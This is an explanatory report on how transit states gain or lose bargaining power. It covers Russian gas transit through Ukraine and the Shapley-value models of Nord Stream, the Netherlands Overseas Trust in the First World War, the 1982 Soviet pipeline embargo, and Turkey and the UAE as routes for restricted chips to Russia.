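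The ten-year contracts of 19 January tied Ukraine's gas price to European prices, with a 20% discount for the first year only. Ukraine also had to pay for at least 80% of the agreed volume, even if it used less. In return, it got higher transit fees from 2010 and the removal of an intermediary company that its prime minister had long opposed. SWP judges that Gazprom gained more, partly because the transit contract had no "ship-or-pay" clause requiring Gazprom to pay for unused pipeline space. Arbitrators in Stockholm nevertheless awarded Ukraine's state gas company, Naftogaz, $4.6 billion in 2018 because Gazprom had shipped less than the contractual minimum. The interruption had also cost Gazprom about $2 billion in sales and damaged both countries' reputations.

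### The end of transit

The crisis strengthened the case for Nord Stream, a pair of pipelines under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany with a capacity of 55 bcm a year. Russia and its western partners completed it in 2012. TurkStream, under the Black Sea, followed in 2020. Transit through Ukraine fell from 117 bcm in 2008 to 56 bcm in 2020. Ukraine stopped buying gas directly from Russia in 2015, so Russia could no longer threaten to cut off Ukraine's own supply. But Ukraine was also losing its leverage over Russia's exports.

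A second Nord Stream would have weakened Ukraine further. In 2018 President Petro Poroshenko warned that it would cost the country $3 billion a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). American sanctions halted construction in December 2019 with just over 10% of the pipeline left to build, so it was of little use to Gazprom as a way around Ukraine that winter. RANE's *The End of Russian Gas via Ukraine Cements Europe's New Energy Landscape* (2025) recounts that Russia signed a new five-year transit contract with Ukraine later that month. Unlike the earlier one, this contract had a ship-or-pay clause.

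Ukraine had hoped that transit would discourage a Russian attack. Russia invaded anyway in February 2022, but its gas kept flowing through Ukraine. *Game over?* (Łoskot-Strachota, Matuszak and Rudnik) notes that deliveries to the EU did not fall even when Ukrainian troops seized Russian territory with important gas infrastructure in 2024. By then Russia had lost most of its pipeline routes around Ukraine. The Yamal–Europe route had closed, and explosions had wrecked the Nord Stream lines in 2022. Ukraine carried about 14 of the 29 bcm that Russia sent Europe by pipeline in 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent. Its share of that trade had recovered, but the gas it carried made up only 4% of Europe's total gas supply, down from 8% in 2021, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

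Transit ended on 1 January 2025, when the contract expired. President Volodymyr Zelensky had rejected any arrangement that sent money to Russia during the war. Slovakia's prime minister threatened to cut electricity supplies to Ukraine, and people in Transnistria, a pro-Russian breakaway region of Moldova, lost their heating. Elsewhere the effects were small. TurkStream became the only pipeline still bringing Russian gas to Europe.

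### Dividing the gain with one transit state

A simple bargaining model shows why the alternatives matter. Suppose exporting gas earns a profit of 100 after production and transport costs, and the producer can't export it without the transit state. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. If they are equally skilled at bargaining, they split the gain from agreement equally and get 50 each.

Now suppose the producer could earn 60 by using a more expensive bypass. It will accept no less than 60, so an agreement adds only 40. Half of that goes to each side, which leaves the producer with 80 and the transit state with 20. If the trade is worth V through the transit state and B through the bypass, then

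transit state's share = (V − B) / 2

In this version of the model, the producer benefits from being able to build the bypass, even if it never does. The transit state's share depends on how much worse that alternative is, so a country may carry nearly all of an exporter's gas and still have little bargaining power.

### The Shapley value

Once several countries are involved, equal splitting no longer gives a clear answer, because their contributions overlap. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is one way to divide the gain. Imagine that the parties join an agreement one at a time. Each receives whatever its arrival adds to the profit the group can make, and its share is the average of that amount over every possible order of arrival. In symbols, for party i among n parties,

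φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any group that does not include i, |S| is the number of parties in it, and v(S) is the most the group can earn on its own.

One producer and two transit states, A and B, can arrive in six possible orders. For each order, the table shows whose arrival makes the trade possible, and therefore adds the full 100, when the gas must cross both states and when it can go through either one.

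| Order of arrival | Gas must cross both | Either route will do |
|---|---|---|
| Producer, A, B | B | A |
| Producer, B, A | A | B |
| A, producer, B | B | Producer |
| B, producer, A | A | Producer |
| A, B, producer | Producer | Producer |
| B, A, producer | Producer | Producer |

If the gas must cross both states, each party completes the trade in two of the six possible orders and gets one third. If the gas can cross either state alone, the producer completes the trade in four orders and gets two thirds, while each transit state gets one sixth.

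A rival route therefore hurts the existing transit state more than it helps the producer. A second route cuts the first country's share from 50 to 16.7. The producer gains only half of what that country loses, and the newcomer gets the rest. The producer gains even less if the new route crosses two countries. *Investment Options and Bargaining Power* (Hubert and Ikonnikova, 2009) includes an example in which Russia can send gas either through Ukraine or, at the same cost, through both Belarus and Poland. Ukraine's share falls from one half to one quarter, but Russia's rises only from one half to seven twelfths.

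Other solutions produce different divisions. The core includes only divisions that no group could improve on by leaving to trade alone. If there are two interchangeable transit states, the core gives the producer everything, because the producer can drop whichever state asks for a fee and deal with the other. The Shapley value gives transit states a larger share, but the mathematics doesn't determine which division real governments will reach.

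### What the bypasses were worth

Hubert and Ikonnikova applied the Shapley value to Russia's gas exports to north-western Europe in the early 2000s. The seven parties in their model are Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Poland, Slovakia, Latvia and Lithuania. For each possible group of these parties, they calculated the highest profit the group could make from the pipelines it controlled and any it could build without crossing a non-member's territory. Russia alone could earn 57% of the maximum by building Nord Stream. Russia and Ukraine together could earn 96%, and with Belarus they could earn the full amount from existing pipelines.

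They also tested two land routes. Yamal 2 would have added a second line through Belarus and Poland. A project they call Bypass would have avoided Ukraine by running through Belarus, Poland and Slovakia. The table gives the resulting shares of profit in per cent. The other four countries get the small remainder.

| Pipelines Russia could use | Russia | Ukraine | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ones only | 57.1 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
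| Existing ones plus Yamal 2 | 60.3 | 22.2 | 14.3 |
| Existing ones plus Bypass | 59.2 | 23.5 | 13.2 |
| Existing ones plus Nord Stream | 79.7 | 15.1 | 5.2 |
| All options, available at once | 82.4 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| All options, after four years | 74.5 | 16.8 | 6.5 |

Nord Stream was the most expensive option, but it helped Russia more than all the others combined because Russia needed no other country's permission to use it. Bypass would have cut Ukraine's share by a quarter but raised Russia's by only two percentage points, since three other countries would have had to agree to it. If Russia already had all the other options, Bypass would have added almost nothing. However, Russia gave up the Bypass plan as one of its concessions in a 2001 deal with Ukraine, so the threat to build it may have been worth more in the negotiations than in the model.

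The last row allows for the time it takes to build new pipelines. Hubert and Ikonnikova assume a four-year delay and discount future profits at 10% a year, which gives a weighted average with about 32% of the weight on existing pipelines and 68% on possible ones. They compare this with the deals Ukraine and Belarus struck in 2001 and 2002, counting both transit payments and discounts on imported gas. In their preferred estimates, Ukraine received 17% to 22% of the profit and Belarus about 6%. The model gives 16.8% for Ukraine and 6.5% for Belarus.

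That is a good match, but the test is weak. It covers only two countries, and the estimates depend on what Ukraine would have paid for gas if it had carried none for Russia, which nobody can observe. Ukraine's predicted share also varies from about 12% to 22% across the delays (two to six years) and discount rates (5% to 15%) that the paper considers reasonable.

*Gas-Pipelines & Power* (Hubert, 2015) uses a later and larger model with 17 players, including importers and rival suppliers such as Norway. It finds that Nord Stream made a lot of sense as a way to gain bargaining power but none simply as a way to move more gas, because Europe's pipelines already had enough capacity in 2009. Nord Stream shifted 3 percentage points of the total gain to Russia and 1.5 to the group of countries that includes Germany. Hubert values each point at €11.1 billion, so the two together gained about €50 billion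 from a pipeline that cost €12 to €15 billion. South Stream, a proposed line under the Black Sea, would have given Russia only 0.8 points for €22 to €30 billion. Russia cancelled it in 2014, though EU objections also played a part.

Hubert also ran the model with the nucleolus, a solution that favours the groups gaining least from cooperation. In that version, none of the pipelines had any real effect on bargaining power. The case for Nord Stream as a bargaining tool therefore depends on whether the Shapley value correctly describes how these countries negotiate. The 2001 and 2002 deals and the choice of which pipelines to build give only limited support for the view that it does.

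### What the model leaves out

These calculations assume that countries will keep a promise about how to divide the profits of a pipeline that doesn't yet exist. Often they can't make such a promise credible. Once an investor has put money into an asset that can't be moved, the other side can demand better terms, a problem economists call hold-up. Suppose that repairing Ukraine's pipes would cost Russia 20 and raise the profit from the trade by 30. The repair is worth doing, but if Ukraine can later claim half of the extra profit, Russia gets back only 15 and won't pay for it.

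Hold-up can also lead a producer to build a bypass that nobody needs. Suppose the bypass in the earlier example earns 60 after construction costs of 25. If the producer trusts the transit state to keep to the 80–20 split, it has no reason to build. But a transit state that can stop the gas this winter, with the bypass still years away, may insist on 50. Once the producer has spent the 25 on construction, the bypass can earn 85, so the transit state's share falls to 7.5. The producer gets 92.5, or 67.5 after construction costs, which is better than 50 even though the two sides together have wasted 25. Hubert and Ikonnikova report a similar result from an earlier model of theirs, in which unreliable contracts encouraged too much investment in Nord Stream and too little in cheap improvements to Ukraine's pipes.

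Some countries avoided the problem by giving up control of their pipelines. Slovakia and the Czech Republic sold theirs to western gas importers, and transit there caused no serious disputes. In Poland, where Gazprom owned nearly half of the pipeline company, courts in 2007 protected Gazprom from a fee increase of just 2%. These countries had much less leverage than Ukraine, but Russia had less reason to build pipelines that bypassed them.

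The model also can't explain why the gas stopped. It assumes that each party knows what the others will accept, so they always reach a deal. Yet in January 2009 Gazprom lost about $100 million a day in European sales after a quarrel over gas worth less than $30 million, even at Gazprom's highest asking price. Pirani and colleagues call the decision to cut deliveries commercially irrational. They suggest that Putin may have wanted to punish Ukraine, or to draw Europe into the dispute and change how transit worked. A government that expects to bargain again may accept large losses to look tough, although a gas exporter also needs its customers' trust.

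War made the money from gas transit less important. By the end, Gazprom was paying Ukraine only about $400 million a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment, while The Moscow Times puts Russia's lost revenue at $4 to $5 billion. Russia was therefore taking in at least $10 for every dollar it paid Ukraine. An ordinary transit state might ask for a bigger share, but a country under invasion may prefer to give up its dollar so that the invader loses ten. If each side counts a dollar gained by the other as a dollar lost to itself, they have no joint gain to divide, however profitable the trade is.

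### Why chips carried by air are different

Ukraine's leverage came from pipes that nobody could move and that took years to replace. A freighter loaded with AI servers can use another airport on its next flight if the airline has landing rights and can find handling crews. If using another hub would reduce the gain from a shipment from 100 to 98, the first hub could expect to get 1. The delay in switching hubs also adds little to the first hub's leverage. In Hubert and Ikonnikova's model, existing routes count for 32% of the outcome when a new pipeline takes four years. At the same discount rate, they would count for less than 1% if the wait were one month.

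Chips are also easier than gas to do without for a while. Bulgaria's stored gas could cover only about a third of its needs, and only for two or three days, whereas a data centre with no new servers keeps running the ones it has. Switching to another shipping hub still costs money, especially when freighters are nearly full. Assembly plants and data centres are more like pipelines, because their owners can't move them to another country in a month. The owners know this before they invest, and may ask for the kind of guarantees Gazprom never got from Ukraine.

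## Embargoes that needed neutrals and allies: the Netherlands in 1914–1918 and the Soviet gas pipeline of 1982

Denmark and Ukraine wanted payment for letting goods through, but a government that imposes an embargo (a ban on trade with an enemy or rival) needs other countries to stop the goods, usually at some cost to their own merchants. Britain needed this help from the neutral Netherlands during the First World War. The United States needed it from its European allies in 1982, when it tried to keep equipment from a Soviet gas pipeline. Dutch businessmen helped to enforce the British embargo until the war ended, while the American one collapsed within five months after the United States extended it to foreign companies.

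### Why Britain could not simply close Rotterdam

By the end of the summer of 1914, German merchant ships had disappeared from the high seas, but neutral ships could still bring food and raw materials to Rotterdam, and barges could take them up the Rhine to Germany. The Declaration of London, a naval code the great powers had agreed before the war, largely protected this trade. It let warships seize absolute contraband, such as weapons, on its way to the enemy even if the ship carrying it was sailing to a neutral port. Warships could not seize conditional contraband, such as food and fuel, which has both civilian and military uses, if it was bound for a neutral port.

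Britain had signed the Declaration but never ratified it. Kruizinga (2005), in *Neutrality in the balance*, describes how the cabinet began to circumvent it. On 20 August 1914 it authorised the navy to seize food bound for Germany through neutral ports. Six days later it told the Dutch that it would treat all their contraband imports as suspect unless the merchant could prove "home consumption", meaning the goods would stay in the Netherlands. By the end of August the British had detained 52 ships. They eventually released most of the ships, but the delays hurt Dutch industry.

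The Dutch government could not easily give the guarantee Britain wanted. A treaty obliged it to keep the Rhine open, and Germany had a large army at the border. The German general staff had dropped its plan to invade the Netherlands because a neutral Netherlands could serve as Germany's "windpipe" for imports in wartime. If the Dutch cut off those imports, Germany would have less reason to leave them alone. The Dutch minister in London privately told the British that his government might even be glad if Britain stopped German-bound cargoes itself, since that would spare the Dutch a quarrel with Germany.

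The Dutch government solved this problem for a few essential goods by importing them itself. It bought grain abroad and promised not to re-export it, and in October it also agreed to act as consignee, the party entitled to receive a cargo, for copper and petroleum. It refused to do this for everything on Britain's growing contraband list.

The Dutch did not get the support they might have hoped for from the United States, the one neutral that Britain was afraid to offend. In September Robert Lansing, a senior State Department lawyer, suggested to the British ambassador that Britain put more goods on the absolute contraband list. This would force the Dutch and other neutrals to negotiate, and they would give in rather than starve. American exporters could then go on selling to them. Britain extended the list on 29 October, after Washington had dropped its demand that Britain accept the Declaration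 as it stood.

### How the Netherlands Overseas Trust worked

A private company could make promises that a neutral government could not. On 10 November 1914 a committee of Dutch businessmen met the seven largest shipping companies and agreed to create such a company, the Netherlands Overseas Trust (NOT). Officially the government had nothing to do with it. The committee's members included Anton Kröller, who ran the country's largest grain-trading firm, and Joost van Vollenhoven, a member of parliament and an expert on shipping. The Trust's chairman was Cornelis van Aalst, head of the Dutch Trading Company, which shipped coffee and tobacco from the Dutch East Indies.

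Anyone importing contraband from overseas had to sign a contract promising not to re-export it to Germany or its allies, and pay a large deposit, according to 1914-1918-online's *Neutrality in times of War*. The Trust then acted as consignee and guaranteed in the bill of lading, the shipping document that travels with a cargo, that the goods would be consumed in the Netherlands. Britain required the shipping lines to carry contraband only under this guarantee, so a merchant could not avoid the Trust by choosing a different ship. The ship had to stop in a British port for inspection on the way to the Netherlands. The Trust signed its first contract on 11 January 1915.

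The deposit gave the Trust some security if a merchant broke the promise. Exclusion was presumably the greater threat, because an excluded merchant had almost no other way to import these goods. Britain left policing inside the Netherlands largely to the Trust. When a member of parliament asked in July 1915 who was responsible if Dutch buyers broke their guarantees, Lord Robert Cecil, a Foreign Office minister, replied that British exporters had no control over goods once they had shipped them to the Trust (Hansard, 21 July).

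Historians and participants disagree about who invented this arrangement. Francis Oppenheimer, the British commercial attaché in The Hague, claimed in his memoirs that he had suggested it to the Dutch committee on 23 October 1914. Charlotte van Manen, who published a six-volume history of the Trust in 1935, wrote that the idea had formed in several minds at once and that Kröller voiced it. Kruizinga doubts Oppenheimer's story, partly because the committee had turned down the same responsibility a month earlier and partly because British policy at the time was to put pressure on the Dutch government. However, Kruizinga's later entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online credits van Aalst and the Dutch trade minister, Willem Treub, with the proposal and says that Oppenheimer took it up. If so, a minister helped design a body that the government said it had no part in.

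### Rations and navicerts

At first the Trust did not reduce Dutch exports to Germany. Merchants could still re-export tea and coffee, which the agreement left free. Dutch farmers could also sell Germany their own produce, and guarantees on imported cargoes did not stop them from exporting butter and cheese while Dutch households ate imported food.

From 1916 Britain and its allies therefore let each neutral country import only as much of a product as it had before the war, so that it would have no surplus to sell to Germany. Suppose a country needed 100,000 tonnes of cotton a year and had imported 160,000 tonnes in 1915. Under the guarantee system, Britain had to find out where the extra 60,000 tonnes went. Under a ration of 100,000 tonnes, it could worry much less about individual bales, because every bale sold to Germany left the neutral country one short. A ration works less well if pre-war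 imports already included goods for Germany, or if the country can export a substitute that it makes itself. Limits on how many AI chips a country may buy use the same idea.

Kruizinga finds that exports from the Netherlands gradually stopped after rationing began. The rations probably did more to stop them than the Trust's guarantees, although the two worked together. Without the Trust, Britain would have had to divide each ration among Dutch importers itself or leave them to compete for it.

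In March 1916 Britain also began issuing navicerts, short for navigation certificates, an idea that came from the American consul general in London. An exporter applied to the British authorities before loading the goods, and if they had no objection to the cargo or the buyer, they issued a certificate that worked like a passport through the blockade. The authorities now did the main examination on paper before the ship sailed, and honest traders had good reason to volunteer the information. Britain revived the system in December 1939, charging American exporters two dollars for each certificate.

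### What the Dutch gained and lost

The Netherlands stayed out of the war and kept receiving overseas imports for most of it. The Trust's founders also persuaded the Allies to exempt several luxury goods from the Indies from the contraband list, then sold them in Germany at a great profit. Van Aalst's company took part in this trade. Britain accepted these sales because the Trust saved it a great deal of work and friction, so even a neutral under heavy pressure could get something in return for its help.

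Germany tolerated the Trust for longer than one might expect. Exports held up in the first year, and the German envoy in The Hague seldom sent Dutch newspapers home. In May 1915 the Trust also set up a subcommittee for German contraband, which helped it pretend to serve both sides. Swiss businessmen founded a similar organisation, and Danish trade associations took on some of the same tasks.

The Netherlands lost control over its own trade under this arrangement. The Trust took over so much economic policy and diplomacy that people called it a state within the state. The arrangement also depended on both sides finding it useful. In 1917 German submarines made the compulsory stop in a British port almost impossible, and the American entry into the war allowed the Allies to tighten the blockade. In March 1918 Britain and the United States requisitioned Dutch merchant ships lying in their ports.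 By then, according to Kruizinga's *The Netherlands*, the Dutch government could no longer cope with the problems the war had caused, and unrest was widespread. The Trust's founders had also come under suspicion in London. Hansard for 19 February 1918 records a member of parliament accusing Kröller of spreading a false story in his newspaper that suited Berlin.

### An American ban on European equipment

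The pipeline disputed in 1982 was to carry gas from Urengoy in Siberia through Ukraine to Western Europe. European firms had contracts to supply turbines and compressors, many of them based on American designs. Nephew (2019), in *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*, gives the forecasts that worried Washington. European imports of Soviet gas would roughly double, from 25.5 billion cubic metres in 1980 to nearly 54 billion in 1988. They would meet about 30% of gas demand in West Germany, France, Italy and Spain, but only 5% to 6% of Western Europe's total energy needs. American officials feared that Moscow could use the gas as a threat. European governments wanted to depend less on Middle Eastern oil and wanted the orders for their factories during a recession.

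In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law and began arresting leaders of Solidarity, the independent trade union. President Ronald Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and on 29 December stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to it. America's allies had about five hours' warning. They doubted that Moscow had ordered the crackdown, and the first measures complicated their own firms' contracts, many of which required American parts.

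The State Department tried to use this uncertainty to bargain with the allies. It offered to leave existing pipeline contracts alone if they made credit more expensive for the Soviet Union. France was ready to help in exchange for American support for the franc. But the Defense Department opposed any deal that let the pipeline go ahead, and Reagan declined to honour the part about the franc. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences. The extension followed the same reasoning as today's foreign direct product rule and also applied to contracts that firms had already signed. Hardt (1982), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, noted that the ban covered all oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union, including equipment unrelated to the pipeline.

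Europeans were angrier still because the United States was selling grain to the Soviet Union. Reagan had ended his predecessor's grain embargo, as he had promised American farmers, and would not bring it back. Nephew also reports that in 1981 Japan agreed, at Reagan's request, that Komatsu would not deliver pipe-laying machines to the Soviet Union. Ten days later the Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American rival, Caterpillar, to export the same kind of machine. The new controls then blocked Caterpillar's exports, and Komatsu took over Caterpillar's $90 million contract, according to Appleton (1984), in *Dresser Industries*.

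### How the allies answered

At first many European companies prepared to obey Washington. A turbine maker that defied it could lose its American parts and customers, whereas European governments were concerned about their authority and their voters. The allied governments therefore needed to change the risks their own companies faced.

Britain already had a law it could use, the Protection of Trading Interests Act, which it had passed in 1980 after American antitrust cases over an alleged uranium cartel. The Act is a blocking statute, a law that forbids or discourages people from obeying certain foreign laws. On 30 June 1982 the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, made an order under the Act declaring that the American controls threatened British trading interests. The order did not itself require companies to do anything. On 2 August he issued directions forbidding four named companies to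 comply with the embargo, including John Brown Engineering of Clydebank, where almost 20% of people were out of work. According to Hansard for that day, he said he had limited the directions to a few firms with existing contracts because he did not want to escalate the dispute. Three more firms received directions by early November.

Let P be a firm's profit from the contract, D the business it would lose if the United States punished it, and F the penalty for disobeying its own government. The firm delivers only if P is greater than D, unless its government directs it to deliver, in which case it delivers if P + F is greater than D. A direction can also reduce D, because the firm can tell Washington that it had no choice.

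Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, made this argument. It had an order for 21 compressors, which it built with technology licensed from its American parent. Past Daily's *France defiant over proposed pipeline* reports that on 22 July the French government ordered companies to supply the pipeline despite the embargo. In August the government requisitioned the compressors, and Dresser said that its French employees faced civil and criminal penalties if they refused. The American government answered that Dresser had encouraged France to issue the order. It also produced testimony that an executive in the parent group had the authority to tell the subsidiary to obey the embargo, and had chosen to disregard it.

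On 26 August the freighter *Borodine* left Le Havre for Riga with three compressors. Two hours later the Commerce Department asked for an order denying Dresser France access to American goods and technology, and got it the same day. Appleton records that other shipments and penalties followed.

| Supplier | Country | Shipment | Date of US penalty (1982) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresser France and Creusot-Loire | France | 3 compressors | 26 August |
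| Nuovo Pignone | Italy | 2 turbines | 4 September |
| John Brown | Britain | 6 turbines | 9 September |
| AEG-Kanis and Mannesmann | West Germany | 2 turbines | 5 October |

The Italian government had made clear that it wanted its firms to ignore the ban. West Germany declared that the pipeline would be built. Papers Past's *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*, a newspaper report from the time, says that West Germany ordered its firms to proceed, although this may mean only that it strongly encouraged them.

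The penalties came too late to stop the first deliveries and could do little about later ones. Dresser France said it already had all the American technology it needed for the Soviet order. After twelve days the Commerce Department narrowed its penalty to oil and gas goods. A federal court in Washington refused Dresser's request to suspend the penalty, but it never decided whether the United States had the right to control a French company in this way.

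A Dutch court did consider that question. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, which are used to search for oil, for delivery to the Soviet Union. Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V* recounts that the company then refused to deliver them because of the embargo. In September 1982 the court in The Hague rejected this excuse, holding that the embargo did not protect the kind of vital interest, such as national security, that might justify applying American law to a Dutch firm.

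### Why Washington lifted the measures

The embargo was hurting American companies. Appleton cites an estimate that a successful embargo would have cost American exporters $300 million to $800 million, and foreign subsidiaries and licensees up to $1.6 billion. Members of Congress began to consider a law to reverse it. The embargo was also unlikely to stop the pipeline. The Soviet Union could use several of its own smaller compressors in place of each Western one, or take equipment from the five domestic pipelines it was building. It had already replaced Western pipe after an earlier embargo, raising its output of 40-inch steel pipe from nothing in 1961 to 600,000 tonnes a year by 1965.

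The National Security Council (1982) discussed the choice on 9 November. George Shultz, the secretary of state, pointed out that the Soviets would eventually finish the pipeline, and that the sanctions would look like a failure if they were still in place then. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, thought the sanctions were at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years as companies found ways round them. He expected a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, to take over the customers of General Electric, which supplied the rotors for many of the turbines. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, replied that Alsthom had shown no sign of doing so in four months and would probably need two years. He wanted to suspend the June measures but keep those from December until the allies had made firm commitments.

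Reagan lifted both sets of measures on 13 November. In a radio address that day (Reagan Library, *November 13, 1982*, 1982), he announced an agreement with the allies to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods, and to monitor credit to the Soviet Union. France said the same day that it "was not a party to the agreement", according to *Saturday November 13, 1982*, Ultimate70s' digest of New York Times reports.

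People still disagree about whether Reagan won anything. Nephew considers the episode a failure, noting that the British and French foreign ministers said the United States had decided unilaterally to lift the sanctions, and that European firms signed Soviet contracts worth $1.5 billion over the next six months. Weinberger told the Council that the allies would not have moved without the pain of the sanctions. The minutes of that meeting support parts of both accounts. The allies' final approval of the agreement depended on what Reagan did about the sanctions, so there was some exchange. But some allies were already asking for assurances that pending deals would not count as "new contracts", and Weinberger called the paper mostly an agreement to consider an agreement. The United States seems to have given up a measure it could no longer sustain in return for promises that required little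 of the allies.

Dobson (2005), in *The Reagan Administration, Economic Warfare*, doubts that American policy had much to do with the collapse of the Soviet economy, though Reagan's admirers credit his economic pressure with helping to bring down the Soviet Union. Whatever the wider policy achieved, delaying one pipeline by a few months can't have contributed much to it.

### Blocking statutes since 1982

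Governments kept blocking statutes but used them sparingly. According to Hansard for 12 March 1993, Britain had by then made orders like those it used against the pipeline embargo in only two other cases, one over American antitrust law and airlines and the other over the American embargo on Cuba. The European Union adopted its own blocking regulation in 1996. It widened the regulation after President Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, according to Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021).

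This time companies did not follow their governments' lead. Nephew, writing in 2019, saw that European firms were still deferring to American wishes and that European governments had little will to do more than object verbally. For a large company, losing access to American banks and customers would cost far more than a contract in Iran was worth, and a European fine was unlikely to be large enough to change that calculation. A company can also stop trading with Iran and cite commercial reasons, whereas in 1982 a specific factory had a specific order to deliver, so everyone could see whether it had obeyed its government.

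### Why the Dutch businessmen cooperated and the allies refused

Britain could hold a ship until somebody guaranteed its cargo. The Dutch needed British permission for much of what they imported, and no other power was willing to protect that trade. In 1982, the United States could not stop the *Borodine* without using force against its allies' trade, so it could only punish the firms afterwards. If the allies defied Washington, their people would still have food and their factories would keep most of their business. The four governments also acted at about the same time, which made it harder for Washington to single one of them out. The Dutch and the merchants of Lübeck had never managed to act together in this way against the Danish toll.

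How each country asked for help also mattered. Britain let a private Dutch company make the promises, so the Dutch government could tell Germany that it had conceded nothing. Reagan claimed authority over companies in Britain and France, and over contracts they had already signed, which turned a disagreement about Poland into one about whether American law applied in those countries. Margaret Thatcher agreed with Reagan about the Soviet Union more than most European leaders did, but her government still ordered firms in Britain not to comply.

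Britain also shared the cost of its embargo better. It allowed the Trust's founders to keep a profitable trade in coffee and tobacco with Germany, whereas the United States kept selling grain to the Soviet Union while telling Europeans to give up their turbine orders. Any rules drawn from these two cases are tentative, since a world war gave Britain means of pressure that the United States lacked in 1982. Even with those means, Britain let some coffee through to Germany to get Dutch help with the rest of the embargo.

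## Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as routes for restricted chips since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies barred their firms from selling Russia the electronics its weapons factories needed. Traders in countries outside the embargo could still buy the same goods and resell them, a problem Britain had also faced in 1914. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) did business with both sides and never joined the sanctions. Washington tackled this trade mainly by threatening foreign banks. It could also offer the UAE American chips, which Abu Dhabi wanted for some of the world's largest AI data centres.

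### Where the electronics went

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan share a list of "common high priority" goods, the 50 types of product that matter most to Russian weapons production. The list includes integrated circuits, navigation equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools. Most are ordinary parts rather than AI processors, but customs data on them show fairly clearly how restricted goods move through third states.

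New routes opened within months. ifo Institute's *Russia Circumventing Sanctions via CIS Countries and Turkey* (2024) found that in 2022 Turkey, Armenia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan exported far more critical goods to Russia than their pre-war trade would suggest, and concluded that sanctions evasion was very likely. JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve* reports that the Balkans, the Caucasus, Central Asia, Turkey and the UAE increased their imports by $133 billion in 2022 and 2023, while Russia's imports from the EU and the United States fell by $114 billion. The $133 billion figure overstates diversion, because several of these economies were growing quickly and would have imported more anyway.

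Russia stopped publishing detailed customs figures in 2022, so researchers have to use its trading partners' figures. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in the Kyiv School of Economics study *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, added up the listed goods that other countries reported exporting to Russia. The countries that report account for 97% to 98% of Russia's total imports. The gaps are important, though, because the UAE publishes no trade figures by product and Kazakhstan's stop in February 2024. An earlier investigation by the same institute put the UAE's share of Russia's imports of listed goods at about 5% in 2023.

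The method also covers only the last leg of the route to Russia. Western countries and their partners export so many of these goods to Hong Kong, the UAE and Turkey for ordinary use that nobody can identify the ones that continue to Russia. Risinger and colleagues therefore consider their totals too low.

Russia's imports of listed goods fell to well under half their pre-war level in the spring of 2022, although its factories needed more of them than before. Direct sales from the sanctioning countries almost disappeared, and China's share rose from between 25% and 30% to about 75%.

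Integrated circuits took a different route. Before the war, Russia bought them mostly from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021 and $63 million that December, when it seems to have been stockpiling. Hong Kong then became the largest source, but its monthly sales did not match even the earlier Dutch supply. Hong Kong, rather than mainland China, took over the trade in processors and controllers. The second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) suggests that many of these chips may still come from Western companies.

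The second edition also casts some doubt on Central Asia's importance. It finds little evidence that the sanctioning countries rerouted their Russian sales on a large scale through Russia's customs-union partners, such as Kazakhstan and Armenia. The main exception is network equipment, where Sweden, the United States and Latvia drove the increase. This need not contradict the ifo study, because a small country's exports can grow many times over and still be a small part of what Russia buys.

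### What Russia paid

Risinger and Hilgenstock measured the extra price Russia paid for each product in each month as

premium = (price paid by Russia ÷ price paid by other buyers) − 1

A premium of 100% means Russia paid double. The premiums are averages weighted by quantity, and extreme prices, which are common in customs records, were capped.

By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. But compared with world market prices, the premium across all of Russia's suppliers stayed below 50% for most of the war. Both figures can be right because they use different benchmarks, and because Russia bought some high-value goods from other suppliers at close to the normal price or below it. The estimates depend heavily on the method used, and some alternative calculations gave contradictory results. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim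 about what caused the premiums.

A study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese prices for controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024 and by 9% for everyone else, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026). Prices for Russian buyers therefore rose by about 72% relative to prices for others (1.87 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 1.72). Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* adds that Turkish sellers raised their prices for sanctioned goods by 25% to 55% compared with other exports. Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings grew by 76% in value between 2021 and 2024 but shrank by 13% in volume, so each bearing cost about twice as much. The dollar value of trade with a hub can therefore rise even when the quantity of goods delivered falls.

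These mark-ups are many times the Danish toll of a couple of per cent, but they go to traders. The Turkish and Emirati governments get at most taxes and jobs from the trade, so they have less to lose by restricting it than the Danish king had, though they have to deal with the merchants who profit.

### The threat to foreign banks

In March 2023, under American and European pressure, Turkey stopped the transit of sanctioned goods through its territory to Russia. The measure did not cover everything that Turkish companies imported and then resold abroad, and Turkey still refused to adopt the sanctions.

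On 22 December 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14114. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) explains that the order let the Treasury punish a foreign bank for handling a significant transaction for certain sanctioned parties, whether "knowingly or unknowingly". Secondary sanctions are penalties on foreigners for dealing with someone already under sanctions. Because the order covered unwitting help, a bank could no longer protect itself by not asking what a payment was for.

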